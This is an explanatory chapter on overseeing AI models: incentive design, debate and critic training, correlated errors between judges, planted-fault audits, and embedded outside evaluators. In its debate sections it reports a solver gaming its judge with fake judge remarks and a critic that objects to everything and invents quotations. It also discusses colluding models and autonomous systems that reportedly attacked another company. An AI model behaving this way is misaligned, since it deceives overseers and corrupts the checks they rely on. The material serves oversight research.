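In the earlier example, further training left the model with 70 good outputs and 30 target errors, and its overseer approved all of them. Suppose that on a close reading, 40 of these outputs look doubtful and 60 look fine, and that 24 of the doubtful ones and 6 of the others are bad. An overseer rewarded for each confirmed fault has a reason to act on these doubts.

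### When it pays to flag a fault

Suppose the overseer gains 4 for flagging a real fault, loses 1 for a false alarm and gets nothing for an approval. If it thinks an output is bad with probability p, a flag is worth on average

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1.

This is positive when p is above 20%, so the overseer flags the 40 doubtful outputs, which each have a 60% chance of a fault, and leaves the other 60, which each have a 10% chance. It earns 24 × 4 − 16 = 80. After the developer removes the 24 confirmed faults, 6 of the remaining 76 outputs are bad, or 7.9% instead of 30%.

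With a gain of G and a loss of L, the overseer flags an output when p is greater than L / (G + L).

| Gain for a real fault | Loss for a false alarm | Flags when p is above | Outputs flagged | Faults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 40 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 40 | 24 |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 100 | 30 |

In the last row the overseer finds every fault by flagging everything, which leaves the developer to check all 100 outputs.

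All of this assumes that someone can tell a real fault from a false alarm. The overseer is rewarded when the checker confirms a fault, so flagging raises its expected reward whenever the chance of confirmation is above 20%, whether or not the fault is real. If the checker recognises only half of real faults, the overseer has to be 40% sure before flagging one. If the checker relies on the proxy score, it will never confirm a target error, and the overseer will learn not to flag them. If the overseer can persuade the checker to accept more than a fifth of its false objections, its best strategy is to object to everything. The reward therefore works only if the developer can confirm faults against evidence other than the shared score.

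### Two advocates or one investigator

Courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when they could hire a single neutral investigator. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why using two opposing advocates can be the cheaper way to get the facts. The supervisor in Tirole's earlier model became the agent's advocate without anyone intending it, but here the principal deliberately hires an advocate for each side.

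In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) model a decision maker who can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A, a good reason for B, both or neither. If only one reason exists, the option it supports is best. If both exist, they cancel out and the status quo is best. The decision maker sees the evidence people bring but can't observe how hard they searched for it or prove to an outsider what it was worth, so a contract can tie pay only to the final decision.

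Suppose that searching one side costs 6 and turns up evidence 40% of the time. The decision maker pays a single investigator only if the decision is A or B, because the investigator could earn a reward for the status quo by doing nothing. But evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo, so an investigator who finds both earns nothing. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the reward, and searching both gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, the chance of finding evidence on exactly one side. Since the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the reward must be at least 6 / 0.08 = 75 to justify it. On average the decision maker then pays 0.48 × 75 = 36 for work that costs 12. If each search succeeded at least half the time, the second search would not raise the chance of the reward, so no reward would be large enough. An investigator who can stop after finding evidence on one side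 has even less reason to search the other, since a second find would cancel the first.

Suppose the decision maker hires two people and pays one only for decision A and the other only for decision B. The advocate for A wins if there is evidence for A and none for B, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. The advocate for B has the same chance of winning. A reward of 25 therefore pays each advocate 6 on average, enough to cover the search cost of 6. The decision maker pays 12 on average, a third as much as before, and gets both sides searched.

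The model assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence. Beniers and colleagues add that the timing of the search matters. If both advocates search over a long period, one may find evidence early, and the other can then hope only to restore the status quo. The decision maker has to reward that outcome too, and so sometimes pays advocates who found nothing. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the decision maker can base the second one's reward on what the first found. This avoids overpaying but delays the decision. An AI critic that reads a finished answer is like the second advocate.

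### Advisers and colleagues who disagree

An adviser may also work harder because they disagree with the decision maker, even without a difference in pay. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same result as the decision maker but starts with a different belief about the facts.

Suppose a manager and an adviser both want a project's budget to be as close as possible to the right figure, and both measure harm by the square of the error. The manager thinks the right figure is about 100 and will choose that budget unless someone studies the question. The manager's and the adviser's estimates each have a variance of 100. Without a study, an adviser who agrees with the manager expects a harm of 100, while one who thinks the right figure is about 120 expects 20² + 100 = 500. A study that settled the question would remove this harm, so it is worth five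 times as much to the second adviser, who is confident that it will change the manager's mind.

Disagreement becomes a problem when a study leaves some doubt, as most do. Suppose a weaker study points to 90, and each person ends up halfway between that figure and their starting belief, with the manager at 95 and the adviser at 105. The adviser would rather the manager stayed at 100, and so withholds the study. A manager who expects this will treat silence as a bad sign and lower the budget, which gives the adviser another reason to find something worth showing. Che and Kartik conclude that greater disagreement produces more effort but less disclosure, and that a decision maker with many advisers to choose from does best with one who disagrees somewhat. For AI oversight, this suggests that an overseer which expects faults may search harder, but that the developer should require it to report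 every test it runs, including those the work passed.

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) is about disagreement between the person who chooses a project and the person who carries it out. Suppose a manager likes project A and the engineers like project B. The engineers will put little effort into A unless they expect it to succeed, so the manager has a reason to choose A only when the evidence for it is good. When the manager does choose A, the engineers can infer that the evidence was good. If everyone liked A, the manager could choose it whatever the evidence, and the engineers would learn nothing from the choice. The drawback of this disagreement is that the engineers are less motivated to work on a project they don't like.

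### Debates, critics and provers

AI researchers have turned the idea of an opposed overseer into several training methods, which differ in who earns a reward and for what.

| Method | Model | Earns a reward when |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Solver | The judge accepts its answer |
| | Critic | The judge rejects that answer |
| Trained critic | Critic | Its verdict is correct, or its advice improves the next draft |
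| Prover-verifier training | Honest prover | Its solution is right and the verifier accepts it |
| | Deceptive prover | Its solution is wrong and the verifier accepts it |
| | Verifier | It correctly tells right solutions from wrong ones |

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone could still pick the honest side. The table shows a later version in which one model proposes an answer and the other attacks it.

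*RefCritic* (2025) trains a critic to assess another model's solutions, rewarding it both for correct verdicts and for advice that leads to better solutions. For tasks without a single right answer, *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the critic name the fault it rates most likely, and a separate validator checks whether the fault is there. The flagging scheme depends on this confirmation.

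In prover-verifier training, a deceptive prover is trained to fool the overseer, called the verifier. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2024 to train models to write mathematical solutions that a small verifier could check. The verifier learns from problems with known answers, practising on the deceptive prover's convincing mistakes. Training a solver to write for a weak verifier can make the solver less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, though the evidence that they were easier to follow comes from reading examples, not from tests with people.

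### What debate has achieved

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments with debate, which gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

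Those studies, some of which used human debaters, tested whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used debate as a training method. The researchers trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

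Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward continued to rise. The solver had learned to add remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. It added them about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and nearly always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

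The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the absence of a decline, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training to avoid one. Training the critic alongside the solver also seems to matter. In preliminary runs, results with a fixed critic were no better than with no critic.

Debate can also help a judge label answers without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Most of the improvement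 came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't match this improvement. A single critique helped as much as a full exchange with rebuttals.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its presence seems to have made the judge less likely to check answers itself. Among correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more.

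Debate seems to help people too. Carro and colleagues asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half started with a false belief about it. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single consultant made no significant difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a weak check. The results for AI judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right about COVID-19 claims 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

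### Critics that object to everything

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It was rewarded more when the judge rejected an answer and wasn't penalized for false objections, so it would object to almost anything. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, which easily swayed the judge.

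Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the arrangement in a companion post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by comparing the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer uses only the solver's first answer, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the solver learns to give better answers.

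This reply is fair for training, and the solver's accuracy did hold up. It doesn't apply to a critic that the developer keeps as a monitor, because people would then act on its objections. False objections also do harm in training, since each one that succeeds withholds reward from a correct answer.

The obvious remedy is to penalise false objections, but the developer would need to know which ones are false. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar, using known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic learned slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge.

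### Judges swayed by rhetoric

Opposed rewards make both sides look for whatever persuades the judge, which may have little to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or a framing that anchored the reader to an early piece of information. The devices shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

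Liu and colleagues kept only those manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. They also gave the device to only one side, and the effects might have partly cancelled out if both had used it. But training doesn't guarantee evenly matched sides. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that, in early runs without a length limit, wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. They had to cap its critiques at 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers impose a restriction of this kind.

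Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's advantage is partly good because it forces the solver to write answers that hold up to hostile criticism. They concede that a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Another option is to let the solver reply. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic.

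### Opponents who gain from the same result

A developer may set up a critic and then reward it for the team's result. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic became too conservative when its reward depended only on another model's answers before and after the critic's advice. It encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. None of the three versions of this reward taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones effectively.

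A joint reward can make an overseer less willing to flag faults. Suppose the overseer still gains 4 for flagging a real fault and loses 1 for a false alarm, but also shares in a team reward worth 3 for every output that passes. Exposing a fault now brings a net gain of only 1, so flagging is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, up from 20%. If the team reward is worth 4, the overseer gains nothing by flagging, however certain it is.

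Debate avoids this by splitting a fixed reward between the solver and the critic. Their shares always add up to 1, so they can't both earn more by cooperating. But two models that both wanted a harmful answer to pass, for reasons other than the reward, could still arrange for the critic to lose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win, and that models which are already misaligned could easily collude. They propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, so that training steers them away from it from the start.

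### Opponents with the same blind spots

In the DeepMind experiments, the solver and the critic were a single model with different instructions. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5. If neither opponent recognises a fault, neither will mention it. In the example at the start of this section, 6 of the 30 target errors were among the outputs that looked fine to the overseer. The developer could get the overseer to flag those 6 only by setting the threshold below 10%, which would make it flag all 100 outputs.

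Defenders of debate can reply that a model often spots a mistake in finished work that it would have made itself. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, the stronger model solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a critic that accepted every answer would have been correct 60% to 74% of the time.

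Accuracy in the DeepMind debates levelled off 2.6 points below the accuracy from training on the right answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. The ceiling could come from mistakes that the model couldn't recognise in either role, or from a judge that rejected valid objections.

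## Giving the overseer different origins or different evidence

Rewarding an overseer for finding faults gives it a reason to look for them, but it will still miss any fault it can't recognise. Two other remedies leave the overseer's goal unchanged. A developer can use an overseer with different origins, which may not share the overseen's blind spots, or give the overseer different evidence, so that it no longer depends on the overseen's own account of the work.

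### Methods that fail in different places

Programs built with the same development process tend to fail together, because the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that having teams deliberately use different methods makes joint failure less likely, because an input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. In theory, joint failure can become even rarer than if the programs failed independently.

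Suppose half the faults in a model's work are in arithmetic and half are in the wording of contracts. Overseers built by method A miss 2% of the arithmetic faults and 18% of the wording faults. For overseers built by method B, these rates are reversed. Both kinds of overseer miss 10% of faults overall.

| Pair of overseers | Both miss an arithmetic fault | Both miss a wording fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
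| Two built by method A | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| Two that err independently | – | – | 1% |
| One built by each method | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Mixing methods helps on average even when the match is less neat than this. Let a and b be the chances that the two methods fail on a given case. Since (a − b)² can't be negative,

ab ≤ (a² + b²) / 2.

The left side is the chance that a mixed pair fails together, and the right side is the average of that chance for a pair of As and a pair of Bs. The inequality holds for every case, so it also holds on average. But a mixed pair can do worse than two overseers built by the better method. If method B missed 30% of each kind of fault, an A and a B would both miss 3% of faults, compared with 1.64% for two As. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the theory to image recognition. Its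 conditions for fewer shared failures include that neither method is superior, that the design choices are logically unrelated, and that the failures they lead to have different causes.

Keeping teams apart can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but that Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, which was an important protection against such mistakes. An AI overseer that knows nothing about the developer's discussions with the overseen may likewise be more independent but worse at noticing that the task makes no sense.

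### What a new vendor changes

Ghanem divides what two AI systems can share into six layers. Buying the overseer from another company reliably changes only one of them.

| Layer | What the two systems may share | Does a new vendor change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public text and code used in training | Usually not |
| Base model | The same original model, or a common teacher | Partly |
| Training procedure and developer | Safety training, reward data, evaluations | Yes |
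| Tools and context | Agent software, instructions, search sources | No |
| Method of verification | A model's judgment, fixed rules or a proof | No |
| Standard of verification | A model's expectations, a written specification or the actual need | No |

A developer who switches to another vendor's judge may keep the same instructions and search results, and still ask a language model whether the work looks right. If someone has planted misleading text in a document that both systems retrieve, it can mislead both, regardless of who built them.

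The layers also differ in how much they matter. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by different models, in different languages and from different prompts. The choice of model had the largest effect on which inputs a program failed on, while the language had some effect and the prompt almost none. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, where a second opinion would be most useful. According to Ghanem, a majority vote among five of the programs captured less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

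*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a backup program helps by dividing the failure rate of single programs by the rate at which two fail together. For example, if single programs fail on 1% of inputs and both programs in a pair fail on 0.05%, the ratio is 20. It would be 100 if the failures were independent. The study used 14 language models and four programming languages. Pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, but the gain depended on the task, the language and the settings used to generate the code.

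### Reward models that differ from the start

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) was an early test of whether it matters how early in training two reward models diverge. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models into an ensemble, in the hope that an answer overrated by one would not be overrated by the others. In some ensembles, the models were pre-trained separately. In others, they shared one pre-trained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the later stage in which they learned to predict preferences. Both kinds resisted overoptimisation better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with separately pre-trained models did best.

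Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because on some tasks all the members made the same error. For example, they gave higher scores to answers laid out as lists, and models optimised against them learned to write lists. Even the separately pre-trained members differed only in their random seeds, having learned from the same text and the same preferences. Combining scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, helps only if at least one member gives the faulty answer a low score. If the members score it 9, 8 and 3, the combined score is 3, but if they score it 9, 9 and 8, it still gets an 8.

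Developers seldom publish enough about how they train their models for outsiders to compare two models' origins directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for traces of those origins in what models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with a file compressor. Two answers compress to a smaller file when their phrasing and structure are similar. After removing the part of this reduction due to length and character frequencies, they tested whether models that wrote less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

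They did, but the relationship was modest. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the average correlation was −0.22. With better measures of meaning, it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13. Panels of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. An existing method of inferring lineage from outputs added no predictive power, although Tieman and Markou could run it only on chat models, which it handles less well. Their own measure can help a developer choose between models, but it can't identify which layer two models have in common.

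### Accuracy or independence

A developer may have to choose between a strong overseer that is closely related to the overseen and a weaker one that isn't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that puts the two advantages on one scale. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between these errors. Both accept the same false claim with probability

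p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Take an overseen model that accepts 20% of false claims.

| Overseer | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the overseen | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, closely related | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| Strong, distantly related | 10% | 0.2 | 4.4% |
| Weak, independent | 30% | 0 | 6% |

The weak overseer beats the strong one only if the strong one's correlation with the overseen is above one third. The weak one is also likely to reject more good work, which this calculation leaves out.

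In practice, switching to another model family gives less independence than assumed in the table. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families assess the same claims, and took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, against 9.8% within a family), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters much more than whether they belong to the same family.

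By the formula, a small loss of accuracy would cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. With a correlation of 0.36, 6.3% of false claims would be accepted by both the strong overseer in the table and the overseen. An overseer from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would do as well only if it accepted no more than about 14% of false claims itself, compared with the strong overseer's 10%. On this evidence, a developer should usually prefer the more accurate overseer unless the alternative differs in more than its family.

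However, the claims in this study came from fixed datasets, not from a model trained to satisfy its overseer. Training the overseen against a score favours outputs on which that score is wrong, and a related overseer will tend to be wrong about the same outputs. The related overseer's error rate and its correlation with the overseen both rise as training continues. A comparison on ordinary test questions will therefore make the related overseer look better than it is, so the developer should repeat the comparison on outputs from the trained model.

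### Evidence the overseen did not supply

Littlewood and colleagues describe an older form of diversity, in which engineers equip an aircraft with instruments that estimate its speed or altitude by different physical principles. A fault that affects one reading may then leave the other intact. Different evidence can help AI overseers in the same way. Suppose an agent reports that it has refunded 50 customers, but five of the payments failed. A second copy of the same model that reads only the report will probably approve it. If the second copy also has the bank's records, it can count 45 payments and so check this claim independently, even though it has the same origins as the agent.

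For software, some of the best evidence comes from tools that don't learn. Ghanem points out that a tool that detects memory misuse doesn't share a language model's assumptions about normal code. But such tools cover little. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unexpected inputs, finds inputs that crash it but not ones that make it quietly leak data. Tests are also much less useful if the overseen writes them, because they will confirm that the program does what its author expected.

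A formal proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone has written down. Engineers have proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, follows its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and it can't establish that the specification is right. If a payroll rule omits night shifts, a program can provably follow the rule and still underpay the staff, and someone who knows what the staff are owed has to notice the error.

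Even simple rules can make systematic mistakes. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied rules that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key. People labelled 5,556 answers as right or wrong, and a rule that required an exact match agreed with them only 76% of the time. It would reject "0.5" if the key gave "1/2". A rule that compared numbers agreed 98% of the time, but it could process only 31% of the answers. The errors also clustered, so when a model answered the same question eight times, the rules' eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. This may be partly because some questions are harder than others. Averaging over repeated attempts therefore removes less of the error than it would if the errors were independent.

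A developer can sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both, they share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent will make more of their errors this way.

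### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes can provide evidence that no model had when it made its judgment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) checked forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions against the known answers. The models' errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies built the models. A user who saw all three agree before the answers were known might have taken this as strong confirmation. However, the results show signs that some of the answers were in the training data, and outcomes are a fair test only when the model couldn't have seen them.

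Outcomes often arrive too late to prevent harm, and a developer usually sees them only for work that the overseer approved. If an overseer rejects a loan, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it. Where mistakes do little harm, a developer can approve a few rejected cases at random and see how they turn out. This is too risky for an action that might delete a customer's data. Faults such as subtly bad advice may never produce an outcome that anyone can trace back to them.

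### Planting faults

A developer can score a judge on planted faults immediately, because the developer already knows where they are. Suppose a developer hides 200 faults in otherwise sound work and the judge misses 20 of them, or 10%. Careful reviewers also find 100 faults that the overseen made itself, and the judge misses 30 of those, or 30%. The coincident-failure ratio is the second miss rate divided by the first, or 30% / 10% = 3.

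This estimate is too high if the planted faults were easier to spot than the overseen's own. If the judge would have missed 20% of planted faults as subtle as the overseen's, the ratio should have been 1.5. The estimate may be too low if a model related to the judge wrote the planted faults, since the judge may share that model's blind spots and miss more of those faults. It may also be too low because the reviewers overlooked some of the overseen's faults. If there were another 50 that neither they nor the judge noticed, the judge missed 80 of 150, and the ratio is above 5.

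Ghanem recommends estimating the ratio separately for each kind of fault. Suppose the judge misses 5% of memory faults and 50% of faults in access permissions, whoever made them. If permission faults are one ninth of the planted faults but five ninths of the overseen's own, the judge will miss 10% of the planted faults and 30% of the overseen's. The overall ratio is 3, but the ratio for each kind of fault is 1. The judge does worse on the overseen's faults because more of them are permission faults, so a tool that checks permissions would help more than a judge from another family.

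Small samples can also mislead. If the judge misses 5 of 50 planted faults, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If it misses 30% of the overseen's own faults, the ratio could be from about 1.4 to 9. The estimate also goes out of date when the developer updates either model, and it means little if the overseer can recognise the planted faults as a test. Ghanem therefore advises developers to keep the set secret and replace it regularly.

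Finding most of the planted flaws in a test doesn't show how many real ones remain. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software, but nobody knows how many other unknown flaws they missed.

### Hiding the order of the auditors

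Information can also be useful because the overseen doesn't have it. Kofman and Lawarrée show how a principal can prevent bribery by withholding some information from two auditors, even though either would take a large enough bribe.

Suppose hiding the truth is worth 18 to the agent. The principal sends one auditor and, if that auditor reports nothing, sends a second auditor half the time. If the second auditor exposes a cover-up by the first, the second earns 16 and the first receives a penalty of 40. The reward must stay below 18 to avoid staged exposures.

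If the auditors never learn who went first, each may expect the other to take a bribe and so not fear exposure. Each will then accept a little over 5, and the agent can afford up to 12. Increasing the penalty makes no difference, because neither expects to suffer it. Always telling the auditors their position also fails. The later auditor demands 16, the earlier one will accept almost nothing, and the agent still gains 2.

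Bribery stops if the principal tells the later auditor half the time and the agent can't find out when. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already lied will refuse anything below 16. Offering both auditors 16 would cost the agent 24 on average, which is more than the secret is worth. If the agent offers less, an informed auditor will expose the cover-up, and the earlier auditor has to allow for that risk. Uninformed auditors therefore want at least 11.2, but the agent can afford at most 10.8.

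Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang showed in *Making Corruption Harder* (2018) that randomising a monitor's pay can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent gains 10 from misconduct and loses 20 if exposed, and the monitor forfeits a bonus by covering up. If the agent knows the bonus, it must be at least 10 to prevent misconduct. The principal could instead toss a coin to set the bonus at either 10 or nothing, and tell only the monitor the result. A bribe of 10 would always secure the monitor's silence but take the agent's whole gain. A token bribe would work only when the bonus is nothing, so the agent would be exposed half the time and gain an average of 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. Either way, the agent gains nothing from misconduct, and the average bonus falls to 5. Ortner and Chassang caution that whether random pay is worthwhile depends on what the monitor and the agent already know about each other.

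These schemes prevent deliberate cover-ups but don't help with faults that both auditors miss. Bribes are also unlikely between most of today's AI models. But hidden randomness can still help with a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. If the developer chooses the judge and the tests at random after the model has finished its work, the model can't tailor the work to a particular judge or test, though it can still aim for whatever all the judges reward.

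### Rotating AI overseers

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists staff rotation among the human precautions that AI developers might adapt. Rotation is meant to stop overseers from becoming too familiar with those they oversee. A fresh copy of a model has no such familiarity, so rotating AI overseers is useful mainly if they have different blind spots.

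Suppose the overseen has a bad habit that appears in ten separate tasks. Judge A never recognises it, and judge B catches it 80% of the time. If A reviews every task, the habit always goes undetected. If the developer picks one of the two judges at random for each task, the chance of catching it is 40% per task, and the chance of missing it all ten times is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The benefit is smaller for a fault that appears only once, and a single undetected fault may cause serious harm. Rotating among several versions of A would not help, since none of them recognises the habit.

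### How much human checking is left

Random inspection by people can find faults that every automated overseer misses, just as the back-checks in Gujarat found the auditors' false readings. The inspectors should record their judgment before they see the automated overseer's result. If 1% of approved outputs are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad output. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the sample would have to be about 30,000 to have the same chance of including it.

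Developers would like a judge model to do most of the grading, with people labelling just enough outputs to correct for its bias. The judge grades every output, people grade a random sample, and the developer uses the differences between their grades to adjust the judge's average. At best, this multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, r² is about 0.26, and the developer needs about 740 labels instead of 1,000.

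Dorner and colleagues showed in 2025 that this saving is at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The developer in the example would therefore need at least 500 labels, whatever correction it used. Developers are most likely to face this limit when evaluating their newest model, if they have no stronger one to judge it. The limit applies to judges that assess answers without other evidence, so a judge that can run the program or read the bank's records may be accurate enough to avoid it.

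## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The developer owns much of the evidence that could correct an AI overseer, such as training records and logs of a model's work inside the company. Outside evaluators can use this evidence only if the developer gives them access. Until recently, most evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work on company premises, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

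In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the role to that of supervisors stationed inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access that month. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

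The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets out five conditions for such access: independence, a range of evaluators, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. More than 100 people signed it, including staff of METR and Transluce, two of the organisations that later sent evaluators into AI companies. All signed in a personal capacity.

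### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto what METR publishes.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the five arrangements with the Forum's conditions.

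| | Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Several evaluators, none owned or governed by an AI company | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
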